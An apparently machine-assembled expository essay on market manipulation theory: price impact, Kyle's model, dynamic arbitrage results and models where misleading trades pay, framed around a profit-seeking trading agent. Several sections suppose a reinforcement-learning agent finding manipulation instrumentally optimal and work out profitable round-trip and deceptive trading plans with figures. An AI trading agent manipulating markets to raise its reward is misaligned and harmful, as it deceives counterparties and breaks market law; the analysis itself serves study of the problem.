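# When market manipulation is the optimal strategy for a profit-seeking trading agent

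## How trades and orders move prices, and what counts as manipulation

Market manipulation means artificially moving an asset's price, or misleading other traders about its worth, in order to profit. The United States has outlawed it in securities markets since 1934. A trader, whether a person or a computer program, can arrive at the same conduct without intending to deceive anyone, just by looking for the most profitable strategy.

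Suppose a trading program is instructed only to make money. It knows nothing about a company that other traders don't know, so ordinary trading in the company's shares would earn it nothing on average. But it has good reason to expect that dealers will raise their prices by ten cents for every 1,000 shares it buys and lower them by only five cents for every 1,000 it sells. Its best plan is to buy 10,000 shares over ten days, letting the dealers assume that the buyer has good news, and then sell the shares over the next ten. *Stock Market Manipulation and Its Regulation* (Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg, 2018) gives this example with a human trader and puts the profit at about $2,000. The dealers lose what the trader gains, although nobody makes a false statement.

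### The order book

Most stock exchanges run an order book, a list of unfilled orders to buy and sell, with prices and quantities, that other traders can see. A trader can add to the list with a limit order, which waits at a stated price until somebody accepts it or the trader cancels it. A market order trades at once at the best price available. The bid is the highest price anyone in the book will pay, the offer is the lowest anyone will accept, and the spread is the gap between them. With a bid of $10.00 and an offer of $10.10, a person who buys one share and immediately sells it loses ten cents. The depth of the book is the quantity waiting at or near these prices.

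A purchase raises the price for two reasons. One is mechanical, in that the order uses up the lowest-priced offers. If 500 shares are on offer at $10.10 and another 500 at $10.15, a market order for 800 buys all the shares at $10.10 and 300 of those at $10.15, which leaves $10.15 as the best offer. New offers at $10.10 may arrive within moments and undo this part of the effect.

The other reason, which matters more here, is suspicion about who is trading. Much of the book comes from liquidity suppliers, firms that quote a bid and an offer all day and hope to earn the spread. The market is largely anonymous, so a supplier cannot tell whether the next buyer is an informed trader, who knows something about the asset's value, or a noise trader, who trades for reasons unrelated to it. As Fox and colleagues explain, the supplier loses on average to informed traders and earns about half the spread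 from noise traders, so it must set the spread wide enough to break even over both. Informed traders buy only on good news, so a buy order is mild evidence that the asset is worth more, and the supplier raises both quotes. Because the supplier sees only the order, an uninformed buyer causes the same revision as an informed one.

### Kyle's λ

The standard model of this price impact, meaning the change in price that one's own trading causes, comes from Kyle (1985), in *Continuous Auctions and Insider Trading*. In its simplest form there is one asset and one auction. A single informed trader knows the asset's true value, v. Everybody else knows only that v is p₀ on average, with standard deviation σᵥ. The informed trader orders a quantity x, and noise traders order a random quantity u, which averages zero and has standard deviation σᵤ. Market makers see the total, x + u, and cannot split it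 into its parts. Competition forces them to set the price at their best estimate of v given that total. The result is a straight line:

price − p₀ = λ × (x + u), where λ = ½ × σᵥ / σᵤ

The total x + u is the net order flow, purchases minus sales. The price moves by λ (lambda) dollars for each share of net order flow. Kyle's measure of depth is 1/λ, the number of shares it takes to move the price by one dollar.

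The one-half follows from two conditions that must hold together, which Jiang (2025) works through in *Module 1*, a set of teaching slides. The informed trader's expected profit from buying x shares is (v − p₀)x − λx², where the first term is the value of the information on those shares and the second is the loss from pushing up the price while buying. The best x is (v − p₀)/2λ, half the quantity that would move the price to v. The market makers anticipate orders of the form β(v − p₀), with β = 1/2λ, and their best forecast of v from the total order flow has slope βσᵥ²/(β²σᵥ² + σᵤ²). That slope must equal λ, and only one positive value of λ satisfies both conditions.

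So λ is high when outsiders are very unsure of the value and low when there is a lot of noise trading to conceal an informed order. Kyle calls this concealment "camouflage".

Kyle (2023), in *Market Microstructure Invariance*, gives the example of a $40 stock whose price moves four cents on an order for 10,000 shares. That makes λ $0.000004 per share, so moving the price by a dollar would take an order for 250,000 shares. The buyer's impact cost is 10,000 × $0.04, or $400, which is a tenth of one per cent of the $400,000 trade. Standard deviations of eight cents for the value and 10,000 shares for the noise trading would give this λ.

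In the model, everyone except the market makers has to use market orders, a restriction Kyle lists among the model's weaknesses, so traders cannot mislead anyone with limit orders they plan to cancel. The model also assumes that market makers respond exactly as strongly to a sale as to a purchase. This assumption is fairly harmless in a theory of informed trading, but it largely determines whether manipulation can be profitable.

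### The unravelling argument

A positive λ means that anyone with enough money can move a price, but they may not profit from doing so. Buying drives the price up and selling drives it back down, so on average the trader buys high and sells low. Aggarwal and Wu (2006), in *Stock Market Manipulations*, call this the unraveling problem.

This can be calculated exactly with Kyle's pricing rule. Suppose an uninformed trader makes a round trip, a series of trades that starts and ends with no holding, in the $40 stock. Buying x = 10,000 shares in one order costs $40.04 each. Selling them in one order returns the price to $40.00, which the trader receives for each share, so the loss is λx², or $400. If the trader splits the purchase and the sale into n equal orders each, the expected loss is λx²/n, or $40 for ten orders each way. Using more orders brings the expected loss closer to zero but never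 turns it into a gain.

The legal scholars Daniel Fischel and David Ross concluded in 1991 that manipulation by trading alone is self-deterring and that the law need not forbid it. They argued first that trades in large liquid stocks hardly move prices, since a holder can always sell and switch to a similar stock. Fox and colleagues reply that this overlooks the suspicion that any anonymous order may come from an informed trader. Fischel and Ross's better argument was that if the market mistakes a trader's purchases for informed trading, it will do the same with the trader's sales, and the second mistake will cancel the first. Fox and colleagues accept this logic but deny that the two price responses must be equal. In their example, the trader pays $10.55 a share on average and makes $2,000, because each 1,000 shares bought raises the price by ten cents while each 1,000 sold lowers it by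 only five. If sales had also moved the price by ten cents, the average sale price would have been $10.55 too, and the trader would have earned nothing.

Such differences occur in real markets. Aggarwal and Wu cite Citigroup's trading in eurozone government bonds on August 2, 2004. The platform's rules required market makers to keep quoting within a restricted spread, so prices could adjust only slowly. Citigroup placed orders to sell €11 billion of bonds within two minutes, later bought back €4 billion, and made a €15 million profit.

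The theory of profitable manipulation is largely about cases where the unravelling argument fails. That argument assumes that sales undo the price effect of earlier purchases. It also assumes that the trader's whole gain comes from the round trip, which is untrue of anyone who holds a contract whose value depends on the price. Finally, it covers only influence that the trader pays for by trading, whereas a rumour, or an order cancelled before anyone accepts it, may cost next to nothing.

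### Kinds of manipulation

Four kinds matter for what follows, and they differ in what the trader uses to move the price or to profit from moving it.

- Trade-based manipulation moves the price by real buying and selling, with no false statement. The program that bought and resold 10,000 shares is an example.
- Order-based manipulation works through offers in the book. Its best-known form is spoofing, placing orders one means to cancel so that others misread supply or demand: a trader who wants to buy cheaply posts large sell orders, waits for others to lower their prices, buys, and cancels.
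- Information-based manipulation works through false or misleading statements. A New Jersey teenager whose case Aggarwal and Wu describe manipulated stocks eleven times by posting on Yahoo Finance message boards, and made $800,000.
- Benchmark manipulation targets a published price, such as a closing or average price, that fixes the payoff of other contracts. An executive whose bonus depends on the share price on a certain day might buy shares just before it.

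These kinds of manipulation can overlap. The executive uses trade-based manipulation to move the benchmark, and a trader can spread a rumour and buy at the same time. The list is also incomplete. Pirrong (2017), in *The Economics of Commodity Market Manipulation*, focuses mostly on corners and squeezes, in which a trader acquires so many contracts for delivery of a commodity that the people who owe it must pay whatever the trader asks. He also repeats an old example of manipulation through a company's real business, in which managers of the American Steel and Wire Company bet against its shares, announced that they were shutting its mills, profited when the share price fell, and then reopened the mills.

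### Where ordinary trading ends

None of this defines what makes a trade manipulative, and people in the field have never agreed on a definition. Pirrong remarks that there are about as many definitions as writers on the subject. A cotton trader once told a Senate committee that manipulation meant "any operation of the cotton market that does not suit the gentleman" speaking.

All large trades move prices, and an informed trader's purchases move them closer to the truth, so price movement cannot be the test of manipulation. Pirrong instead defines manipulation as intentional conduct that pushes a price away from its competitive level. This definition fits corners well, but it fits less well with a practice examined in *Manipulating Citadel* (Fox, Glosten and Guan, 2024). Some firms fill small investors' orders at prices slightly better than the best quotes on the exchanges. A trader can shift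 the exchange quote, send an order to such a firm, and trade at a price based on the shifted quote. *Manipulating Citadel* concludes that if people did this freely, prices would probably become slightly more accurate, so a definition based only on price distortion would miss the practice. The paper still favors a ban, because the practice makes trading more expensive for others and wastes resources.

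Other definitions depend on the trader's purpose. Kyle and Viswanathan (2008), in *How to Define Illegal Price Manipulation*, would reserve the term for traders who intend a scheme that undermines economic efficiency. Fox, Glosten and Rauterberg first rule out every other reason for a trade, such as information, saving, spending or adjusting risk. They then ask whether any remaining trading could be profitable only because of the trader's own effect on the price. On this view, someone who happens to buy and sell at a lucky moment, unaware that prices would respond unevenly, is not a manipulator, although the record of their trades might look identical to a manipulator's.

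In Kyle's formula for the informed trader's profit, (v − p₀)x − λx², price impact reduces profit through the term −λx², so the trader would earn more if the orders didn't move the price. A pension fund selling a large holding also loses money to price impact, which is why it spreads its sales out. A trade-based manipulator, by contrast, profits from price impact and would have no reason to trade without it.

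This works in theory, but in a real market v is unknown, one order may serve two purposes, and an outsider sees only purchases followed by sales. Better drafting would not remove this difficulty, because trade-based manipulation depends on it. Aggarwal and Wu credit the economists Franklin Allen and Douglas Gale with showing, in 1992, that such manipulation can be profitable when other traders cannot tell whether a large buyer knows something or only wants to move the price. If the trading record alone were enough to tell the two kinds of buyer apart, other traders could do so too, and the manipulator could not fool them. A regulator has some advantages over those traders because it can learn names, read emails and look at what happened afterwards. If the trader is a program, the regulator can also inspect its goal.

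### Profit objectives and position objectives

A trader with a profit objective is judged only by the money it makes. A trader with a position objective instead has to buy, sell or protect a particular holding at the best price or value it can get. For example, it might have to sell two million shares by Friday or keep a portfolio from losing value before the end of the quarter.

The unravelling argument applies mainly to a trader that begins and ends with no holding, because it has to make its gain within the round trip. A trader with a large holding can lose money on the trades that move the price and make much more on the rest. Fox and colleagues give the figures for one example, *United States v. Mulheren*. The investor Ivan Boesky and a partner held about 6.7 million shares of Gulf & Western, which had said it would buy Boesky's block at the stock exchange price at the time of sale.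 One morning John Mulheren's firm bought 75,000 shares, and the price rose from $44.75 to $45. Within ten minutes the two holders called the company and sold. The extra $0.25 a share was worth $1,678,925 to them, about 26 times the $64,406 that Mulheren's purchases had lost by the close. A jury convicted Mulheren, taking the purchases to be a favour to Boesky, but an appeals court reversed the conviction in 1991.

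Reinforcement learning can train an agent to pursue either kind of objective. The agent learns by trial and error, taking actions, receiving a numerical reward, and adjusting its behavior to increase that reward. If the reward is trading profit, a dollar made from a good forecast counts the same as a dollar made by misleading a counterparty. Manipulation is instrumentally optimal when it is the best way to achieve the agent's goal, even if the agent has no concept of manipulation and no liking for it.

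Whether manipulation is optimal depends on both the agent's goal and the market, and by itself it predicts little about what the agent will do. The ten-day purchase in the opening example shows a profit only after the selling has begun, and an agent that learns by trial and error may give up on it long before then. Another agent may find the plan and not use it, or face a penalty large enough to make a different plan better.

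## When buying and then selling back is profitable

The unravelling argument holds if a trader's sales push the price down as far as the purchases pushed it up. That depends on the shape of price impact, meaning how the price change grows with order size. *Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage* (Huberman and Stanzl, 2004) works out which shapes leave an uninformed trader nothing to gain. This trader has no opinion about where the price is heading but has closely studied how it responds to trades. Many trading programs would fit that description.

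In Huberman and Stanzl's model, this trader and many others send market orders at regular intervals, and random news moves the price in between. An order's immediate impact determines the price at which it trades, and its permanent impact shifts the price for every later order. Huberman and Stanzl call a round trip with a positive expected profit a price manipulation. Later writers call it a dynamic arbitrage, which is a better name here because the law also counts many other practices as manipulation.

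A quasi-arbitrage is a series of ever larger round trips in which both the expected profit and the ratio of expected profit to its standard deviation grow without limit. Even a risk-averse trader would always want to trade more, so there would be no optimal amount of trading. Huberman and Stanzl regard a market that allows this as unworkable.

"Price Manipulation and Quasi-Arbitrage" (Huberman and Stanzl, 2004) shows that when price impact follows the same rule at all times, only linear permanent impact rules out quasi-arbitrage. Linear impact means that an order for four shares moves the price exactly four times as far as an order for one, and that a sale lowers the price exactly as much as an equal purchase raises it.

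### Buying slowly and selling at once

Suppose an order for v units permanently moves the price by √v dollars, up for a purchase and down for a sale. Each order trades halfway between the price before it and the price after it. A trader buys four units in separate one-unit orders, then sells all four in a single order. Prices in the table are relative to the starting price, which cancels out because the trader pays it on four units and gets it back on four.

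| Order | Price before | Price after | Trading price | Cash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | −0.5 |
| Buy 1 | 1 | 2 | 1.5 | −1.5 |
| Buy 1 | 2 | 3 | 2.5 | −2.5 |
| Buy 1 | 3 | 4 | 3.5 | −3.5 |
| Sell 4 | 4 | 2 | 3 | +12 |

The purchases cost 8 and the sale brings in 12, for a profit of 4. The trader ends up holding nothing, but the price is 2 higher than at the start.

With linear impact, where an order for v units moves the price by v, the four purchases still cost 8. The sale of 4 units now moves the price from 4 back to 0 and trades at 2 per unit, so it brings in 8 and the profit is 0.

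With impact v², the same plan loses money. The purchases cost 8 again, but selling all 4 units at once moves the price by 16, from 4 to −12, and trades at −4, so the trader loses 8 + 16 = 24. Reversing the speeds yields a profit of 24. Buying 4 units at once moves the price from 0 to 16 and trades at 8, which costs 32. Selling them one at a time at 15.5, 14.5, 13.5 and 12.5 then brings in 56.

In both profitable cases, the trader buys with orders that move the price a lot per unit and sells with orders that move it little per unit. Under √v, a concave curve, small orders have the most impact per unit, so the trader buys slowly and sells fast. Under v², a convex curve, large orders have the most impact per unit, so the trader buys fast and sells slowly. When impact is linear, orders of every size have the same impact per unit, so the trader has no difference to exploit.

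Huberman and Stanzl's proof applies this idea in steps. If purchases of some size move the price more than sales of that size, the trader buys m times and then sells m times, as in the opening example of the ten-cent and five-cent dealers. If sales move it more, the trader sells first and buys back. Once purchases and sales are symmetric, if orders of some size have a different impact per unit from one-unit orders, the trader can buy in whichever size moves the price more per unit and sell in the other, as above. The expected profit grows with m², because each extra purchase raises the value of everything the trader has already bought, while the costs of individual trades grow only with m. If the trader in the table buys n single units and sells them in fours, the profit is n²/4, or 4 for four purchases and 2,500 for a hundred.

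Even fairly ordinary quoting rules can fail this test. Huberman and Stanzl describe dealers who quote a bid and an offer around a midpoint, for up to a set number of shares, and who move the midpoint halfway towards the last trading price after each trade. Every trade shifts the midpoint by a quarter of the spread, however small the trade is. Someone who buys eight shares one at a time pays a total of 11 spreads more than the shares' value at the starting midpoint. Selling all eight together, if the quote covers that many, brings in 12 spreads more than that value, for a profit of one spread. With a hundred shares, the profit is more than 1,100 spreads.

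### What an order pays for itself

The examples with √v, v and v² assumed that an order pays half its own impact. This assumption matters even when impact is linear. Suppose that an order for v units shifts the price permanently by θv and trades at the previous price plus κv. Write the orders as v₁, v₂ and so on, positive for purchases and negative for sales. The i-th order trades at θ(v₁ + … + vᵢ₋₁) + κvᵢ above the starting price, so the expected profit is

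−θ × (sum of vᵢvⱼ over all pairs with j < i) − κ × Σv²

In a round trip the orders add up to zero, so the square of their sum is zero too. That square equals Σv² plus twice the sum over pairs, so the sum over pairs must be −½Σv². Substituting gives

expected profit = (θ/2 − κ) × Σv²

In Kyle's model, a trader pays the full price impact of each order, so κ = θ and every round trip loses money. At κ = θ/2, a round trip breaks even regardless of the order sizes. When κ is below θ/2, every round trip is profitable. For example, with θ = 1 and κ = ¼, a trader who buys 4 units at 1 each moves the price from 0 to 4, then sells them at 3 each for a profit of 8.

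When κ is this low, prices respond mostly after the trader has bought at the old quote. The bond platform that Citigroup exploited in 2004 worked somewhat like this. Huberman and Stanzl prove that linear permanent impact rules out profitable manipulation as long as immediate impact is at least half of it, and the immediate part can then have almost any shape. When permanent impact is not linear, charging the trader more per order only raises the number of trades needed to make a profit. If the orders in the √v example pay their full impact, four purchases and one sale of four lose 2, but eight purchases and two sales of four earn 4.

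A market with linear price impact can also be manipulated if the impact changes over time. In another of Huberman and Stanzl's examples, a share costs $10 and each share bought raises the price by $1. The trader buys one share at $11 and another at $12, waits until the market is deep enough to absorb a sale without the price moving, and sells both at $12. The profit is $1, and doubling the orders quadruples it.

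With two assets, buying and then selling back can be profitable unless trading A affects the price of B as much as trading B affects the price of A. Huberman and Stanzl give a case in which each share of A bought raises A by $1 and B by 50 cents, while each share of B bought raises only B, by $1. Trading one share at a time, the trader buys three shares of B and then eight of A, then sells the B and then the A. The eight purchases of A raise B by $4, so the trade in B earns $9. The trade in A loses $8, which leaves a profit of $1.

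### Impact that fades

Real price impact partly wears off. Gatheral (2010), in *No-dynamic-arbitrage and market impact*, asked what this does to the theorem. In Gatheral's model the price at time t is

S(t) = S(0) + ∫ f(v(s)) G(t − s) ds + noise

Here v(s) is the rate of trading at an earlier time s, f gives the impact of trading at that rate, and G gives the fraction of the impact that remains after a delay of t − s. If G never falls, impact is permanent and f must be linear, as before. If G falls, buying and then selling at one constant rate always loses money, so a profitable plan has to use different rates.

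The most common assumption had been exponential decay, where impact loses a fixed percentage in each unit of time. Under that assumption, only linear impact rules out profitable round trips. Gatheral's 2008 slides, *No Arbitrage and Market Impact*, give an example with f(v) = √v, where v is the trading rate. The trader buys at rate 0.2 for five-sixths of the period and sells at rate 1 for the rest, while impact decays at a rate of 1 per period. The expected cost is −0.001705, a small profit. Faster decay doesn't remove the profit, because the trader can shorten the period to match. *Cross-impact and no-dynamic-arbitrage* (2016) restates the general result that any decay starting from a finite level permits dynamic arbitrage unless impact is linear. A quick enough round trip finishes before much of the impact has faded, so the impact is effectively permanent.

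Power-law decay, with G(t) = t^−γ and γ between 0 and 1, escapes this argument because its fall is infinitely steep at the first instant. Let impact follow f(v) = v^δ, so that δ = ½ is the square root and δ = 1 is linear. Suppose the trader buys at a small fraction ε of the rate at which it later sells. For tiny ε, the expected cost is proportional to

ε^(2−γ) − (1 − γ) × ε^(1+δ)

The term with the smaller exponent dominates as ε shrinks. The plan is therefore profitable if 1 + δ is less than 2 − γ, which means that excluding it requires

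γ + δ ≥ 1

Impact has to be closer to linear the more slowly it fades. Gatheral derives another condition from very fast trading, where a buyer nearly exhausts the order book and impact rises sharply. Buying at almost the maximum rate and selling more slowly is then profitable unless γ is at least 2 − log 3/log 2, or about 0.415. Published estimates had put δ near 0.6 and γ near 0.4, so their sum was almost exactly on the boundary. Gatheral took this as a sign that the absence of dynamic arbitrage links the two exponents.

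Both conditions come from plans that buy at one constant rate and then sell at another, so they guarantee nothing about more complicated plans. *Optimal execution with nonlinear transient market impact* (2014) made this point and found profitable round trips numerically where γ + δ ≥ 1. It also distinguishes a weaker kind of manipulation, which matters for traders with a holding to sell. In *Price manipulation in nonlinear transient impact models*, Lee (2026) then showed that Gatheral's model with power-law decay allows dynamic arbitrage for every δ other than 1.

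In Lee's proof, a trader switches rapidly between buying and selling. If impact is again √v, the trader can buy at rate 1 for four-fifths of the time and sell at rate 4 for the remaining fifth. Purchases and sales cancel, but their average impact is 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.4, so the price rises while the trader accumulates nothing. The cost of this manoeuvre approaches zero as the switching gets faster. The trader profits by making a small ordinary purchase beforehand and an equal sale afterwards.

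At δ = γ = ½, one profitable plan is to sell slowly throughout and buy back in 64 short bursts during the last 30% of the period, each at about 52 times the selling rate. Swapping purchases and sales works equally well. Lee proves that buying at a constant rate and then selling at a constant rate is never profitable at these exponents, so an agent that tried only such plans would miss the profitable ones.

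### Measured impact is concave

Institutions usually split a large order into many small ones and trade them over minutes or days. Farmer, Gerig and colleagues (2010), in *How efficiency shapes market impact*, call the whole a metaorder. Its average effect on the price roughly follows a square-root law:

price change ≈ c × σ × √(Q/V)

Q is the size of the metaorder, V the day's trading volume, σ the size of a typical daily price move, and c a constant. Quadrupling the order only doubles its impact.

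Extensive evidence supports a concave curve. *Strict universality of the square-root law in price impact across stocks* (2024), a survey of the whole Tokyo Stock Exchange, finds that the exponent is consistently about 0.5 across stocks. *Generating realistic metaorders from public data* (2025) recovers the square-root law for Euro Stoxx futures over a ten-thousandfold range of order sizes. *Empirical Confirmation of the Square-Root Law of Market Impact* (2026) finds that a square root fits 178 trading days of data on Apple shares clearly better than a straight line or a logarithm. It estimates c at 0.69, or 0.34 after a correction for bias. With c at 0.69, buying 1% of the day's volume moves the price by about 7% of a typical daily move, and buying 4% moves it by about 14%.

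The futures and Apple studies assembled metaorders from public trades without knowing who made them, so their results depend partly on how they grouped the trades. The Apple study also fixed the exponent at one half and compared that curve with alternatives, instead of estimating the exponent. For very small orders, the Tokyo survey describes impact as linear, and the futures data don't rule that out. Where impact is linear, a manipulator gains nothing by splitting purchases more finely, though small and large orders still differ in impact per unit.

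Huberman and Stanzl also cite several studies in which large purchases move prices more than large sales, and others from markets where the reverse holds. Taken literally, all these estimates imply that the markets are full of quasi-arbitrage. Huberman and Stanzl leave open whether traders have missed real opportunities or the estimated models are wrong, perhaps because they ignore changes in price impact over time.

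If each trade's impact follows the square-root law before it fades, as in Gatheral's model, power-law decay makes the simplest plans for buying and selling back unprofitable, but Lee's result shows that more elaborate ones can still be profitable.

### Trading costs and volatility

Gatheral's inequalities leave out the spread and similar frictions, which make manipulation harder. A spread sets a minimum size for profitable manipulation. In the √v example, buying n units one at a time and reselling them four at a time means trading 2n units. If each unit costs an extra s dollars in spread, the profit is n²/4 − 2sn, which is positive once n exceeds 8s. Lee finds the same pattern under fading impact, where doubling every trading rate doubles the cost of the spread but multiplies the gross profit by 2^(1+δ), or about 2.8 for the square root.

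Fast trading also becomes disproportionately expensive as the trader uses up the nearby offers in the book. Lee represents this with a cost that rises with the square of the trading rate. Together with a spread, a large enough such cost eliminates dynamic arbitrage for every concave power law over a fixed period, but how large it must be depends on the length of the period. When γ = ½, making a plan four times as long at the same trading rates multiplies its costs by four and its gross profit by eight. So in the model, trading costs block short manipulations but leave sufficiently long ones profitable. The model doesn't allow for other traders noticing and responding, which they have more time to do during a long manipulation.

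Volatility deters this strategy less as the number of purchases grows, because the expected profit rises faster than its standard deviation. Suppose that news moves the price randomly between orders in the √v example, with a standard deviation of $5, five times the impact of a single purchase. Four purchases and a sale have an expected profit of $4 and a standard deviation of about $27, which few traders would want. With 100 purchases the figures are $2,500 and about $3,200, and with 10,000 they are $25 million and about $3.2 million. This rising ratio makes the strategy a quasi-arbitrage. But 10,000 purchases raise the price by $10,000, and the example assumes that counterparties never change how they respond, so it is weak evidence of what a real trader could achieve.

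When price impact fades, trading for longer is a less effective way to raise expected profit relative to risk. With γ = ½, extending a plan over a longer period raises its expected profit and its standard deviation in the same proportion. To improve the ratio, the trader has to trade faster, at higher cost, or repeat the round trip many times.

### Single trades and split orders

The square-root law describes whole metaorders, whereas Huberman and Stanzl's theorem is about the response to each order within them. The two are compatible if impact is linear at each moment but weakens as a metaorder proceeds. Guéant's *Permanent market impact can be nonlinear* (2013) models this by making the impact of the next share depend on how many the trader has already bought or sold. The rationale is that other traders see the extra volume, expect more, and add their own orders.

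In this model, a trader who has bought x units has raised the price by √x. Buying four units continuously costs 16/3 (about 5.33) more than four units would at the starting price. Selling them moves the price back down the same curve and brings in the same extra amount, whatever the speed. The first units sold have little impact because they undo the last ones bought, whose impact was also small. In the √v example, every order instead started again at the steep end of the curve.

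Lee obtains a similar result for fading impact by changing the order of operations. Gatheral's model applies a concave function to each trade, and the resulting impact then fades. Lee instead adds up past trades first, with older trades counting less, and the price responds to the square root of the total. With this ordering, no round trip is profitable under power-law decay. *Fredholm Approach to Nonlinear Propagator Models* (2025) uses the same ordering to study optimal trading.

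Other models derive concave impact from traders who keep their orders out of the book until the price has moved far enough to interest them. As the price rises, more of these traders sell to the buyer, so each further purchase moves the price less. *A fully consistent, minimal model for non-linear market impact* (Donier, Bonart and colleagues, 2014) and *A Generalized Langevin Model of Latent Liquidity and Concave Price Impact* (Itkin, 2026) both obtain concave impact this way without dynamic arbitrage. Itkin's result assumes that the visible depth of the book stays constant and measures costs using the logarithm of the price.

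These models reconcile concave metaorders with the absence of dynamic arbitrage, but it is less clear that real markets work this way. *The "double" square-root law* (2025) uses Tokyo data that identify the traders, and finds that the small orders within a metaorder already have square-root impact once the market has had time to absorb them. This impact then fades with the inverse square root of time. If each order separately followed these rules, δ and γ would both be ½, values at which Lee's 64-burst plan makes money. As *The Subtle Interplay between Square-root Impact, Order Imbalance & Volatility* (2025) notes, there is no agreed explanation of the law that could show which reading is correct.

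Guéant's model also applies only if the market responds to the trader's running total, which nobody else can see in an anonymous market. A trader could space out four purchases so that they look like unrelated metaorders, then sell everything as a single metaorder. If each purchase has the impact of a new metaorder, the numbers in the table apply again, less any impact that faded between purchases.

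Existing measurements don't show whether this would work. As Gatheral points out, impact estimates average over purchases, sales and market conditions, and most of the traders in the data were only buying or only selling, not buying and then selling back. A concave curve fitted to such data may therefore imply a dynamic arbitrage that doesn't exist in the real market. But the arbitrage does exist in a simulator that applies the curve to each order separately, and learning agents can exploit it there.

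## When other traders' beliefs and habits make manipulation pay

A price-impact curve shows how far prices move after an order, but not why. Prices move because other traders infer something from the order or follow a habit, such as chasing rising prices. A model that includes those traders can explain the uneven price response a manipulator needs. In some models, manipulation stays profitable even when everyone knows that manipulators exist.

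### An uninformed buyer who might be informed

In *Stock-Price Manipulation*, Allen and Gale (1992) model a market where an uninformed buyer can profit because the other traders, though all rational, suspect that the buyer is informed.

*Behavior Based Manipulation* (Zhou and Mei, 2003) models a market with three dates, many identical small investors and two possible large traders. One large trader sometimes receives private information, and buys at date 1 only then. The other, the manipulator, can see whether the first has any information. When there is none, the manipulator occasionally enters and places the same order an informed trader would place. Small investors see a large purchase but cannot tell who made it, so the price reflects both possibilities. The manipulator sells at date 2, before the share's value becomes known at date 3. Economists call this a pooling equilibrium, because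 two types of trader act alike and everybody else holds correct beliefs about how likely each type is.

In an invented example, a share is worth $14 if the large buyer has good news and $10 if there is no news. At date 1 a manipulator buys 1,000 shares at an average of $10.50 from holders who have not yet noticed the buying. At date 2 other investors notice. If they put probability p on the buyer being informed, a share is worth 10 + 4p dollars to them. If informed buyers and manipulators are equally common, p is ½ and competition raises the price to $12. The manipulator sells everything at that price and makes $1,500.

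At date 3 no news arrives and the share is worth $10. The investors who paid $12 have lost $2,000, of which $1,500 went to the manipulator and $500 to the holders who sold early for more than $10. Buying at $12 was still reasonable. When the large buyer does have news, investors who buy the same number of shares from ordinary holders gain $2 on each, so they break even on average at $12 and profit on average at any lower price. If they ignored all large purchases, they would avoid losses to manipulators but miss the gains from following informed buyers.

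The manipulator profits when 10 + 4p is more than 10.50, which means p must be above one in eight. The strategy is therefore profitable as long as there are fewer than seven manipulators for every informed buyer. If investors were sure that the buyer knew nothing, they would pay only $10 and the manipulator would lose 50 cents a share.

The example simplifies by letting some holders sell before they notice the buyer. Allen and Gale's investors are all rational, and a rational holder should hesitate to sell to someone who may know more. According to Zhou and Mei, the model therefore works only if small investors are much more risk averse than large traders, which gives the small investors a reason to sell. Manipulation must also be rare. The informed trader must also behave rather oddly, buying the same quantity whether the news is good or bad, and staying out without news even though the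 share offers a positive expected return. Because of these requirements, the model is better evidence that such manipulation is possible than that it is common.

Aggarwal and Wu extend it by adding information seekers, rational traders who watch prices, volume and rumours for signs that an informed party is buying. Information seekers compete with each other for the shares the manipulator wants to sell. In the example above, a lone information seeker might get them for $11, while several would bid the price up to nearly $12. Aggarwal and Wu find that more information seekers can raise the manipulator's profit and make the market less efficient.

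### When purchases move prices more than sales

The dealers in the opening example raised their prices more after purchases than they lowered them after sales. Allen and Gorton (1991), in *Stock Price Manipulation, Market Microstructure and Asymmetric Information*, explain why dealers might do this. Some people have to sell shares at once because they need cash, whereas uninformed buyers can usually choose when to buy. These buyers do best to buy at the same time as each other, when they are less likely to trade with someone informed. At other times, a purchase is more likely than a sale to come from an informed trader.

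Suppose a share is worth $9 or $11 with equal probability. Out of 100 orders, 20 come from informed traders, 60 from people selling because they need cash, and 20 from uninformed buyers. Purchases make up 40 of the orders if the share is worth $11 and 20 if it is worth $9. A purchase therefore doubles the odds on $11, and a dealer who aims to break even charges $10.33. A sale cuts the odds by only a quarter, so the dealer pays $9.86. Starting from $10, a first purchase raises the price by 33 cents, while a first sale lowers it by 14 cents.

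An uninformed trader who buys one share and immediately sells it loses 13 cents to the spread. Buying three shares in a row costs $10.33, $10.60 and $10.78. If nobody else trades in between, selling them brings in $10.71, $10.64 and $10.54, for a total profit of 18 cents.

The manipulator's profit would disappear if there were equal numbers of uninformed buyers and sellers. It also depends on dealers not expecting manipulation, because dealers who do expect it will treat purchases as weaker evidence of good news. Chakraborty and Yilmaz (2004), in *Informed Manipulation*, point out that the manipulator earns exactly zero in every equilibrium of Allen and Gorton's model.

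### Informed traders who start by trading the wrong way

A trader with real information can still have an incentive to mislead. In Kyle's equilibrium, an informed trader always buys when the asset is underpriced and sells when it is overpriced. Chakraborty and Yilmaz study a market in which the trader may do better by first trading in the opposite direction at a loss.

In Chakraborty and Yilmaz's model, an asset is worth either $0 or $1. A single trader deals with competing market makers over T rounds, and in each round buys one unit, sells one unit or does nothing. The market makers don't know whether the trader is informed or is a noise trader. Chakraborty and Yilmaz call a strategy manipulative if it includes a trade that an informed trader knows will lose money by itself. They prove that when T is large enough, every equilibrium involves manipulation.

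The proof assumes the opposite, that informed traders with bad news never buy and those with good news never sell. A trader with bad news could then buy once, at a loss of at most $1. After seeing a purchase followed by a sale, the market makers would conclude they were facing a noise trader and go back to quoting λ, the asset's initial expected value (here the probability that it is worth $1, not Kyle's measure of price impact). The trader could sell at λ in each remaining round, for a total profit of at least λ(T − 1) − 1. Selling honestly from the start earns less than kλT, where k is a constant below 1, because the market makers learn from each sale. With enough rounds the deceptive strategy earns more, which contradicts the assumption.

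Chakraborty and Yilmaz also give an example with three rounds. The market makers believe there is a 90% chance that the trader is informed and a 25% chance that the asset is worth $1. A trader with good news who buys every time pays about 86, 93 and 96 cents and earns 25 cents in total. If the market makers expect this honest behavior, the trader can sell first at 1.7 cents, losing 98 cents, and then buy twice at 25 cents, for a total profit of 52 cents.

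Market makers who know about this trick are harder to fool. In the equilibrium Chakraborty and Yilmaz calculate, a trader with good news sells first only 1.6% of the time, and the market makers charge 35 and 42 cents for the next two purchases. The trader's profit is just 1.4% higher than under honest trading. A trader with bad news gains 16% without manipulating, because a sale is now slightly weaker evidence of bad news. The noise traders pay for these gains, since the market makers break even. They keep trading because their reasons have nothing to do with the asset's value.

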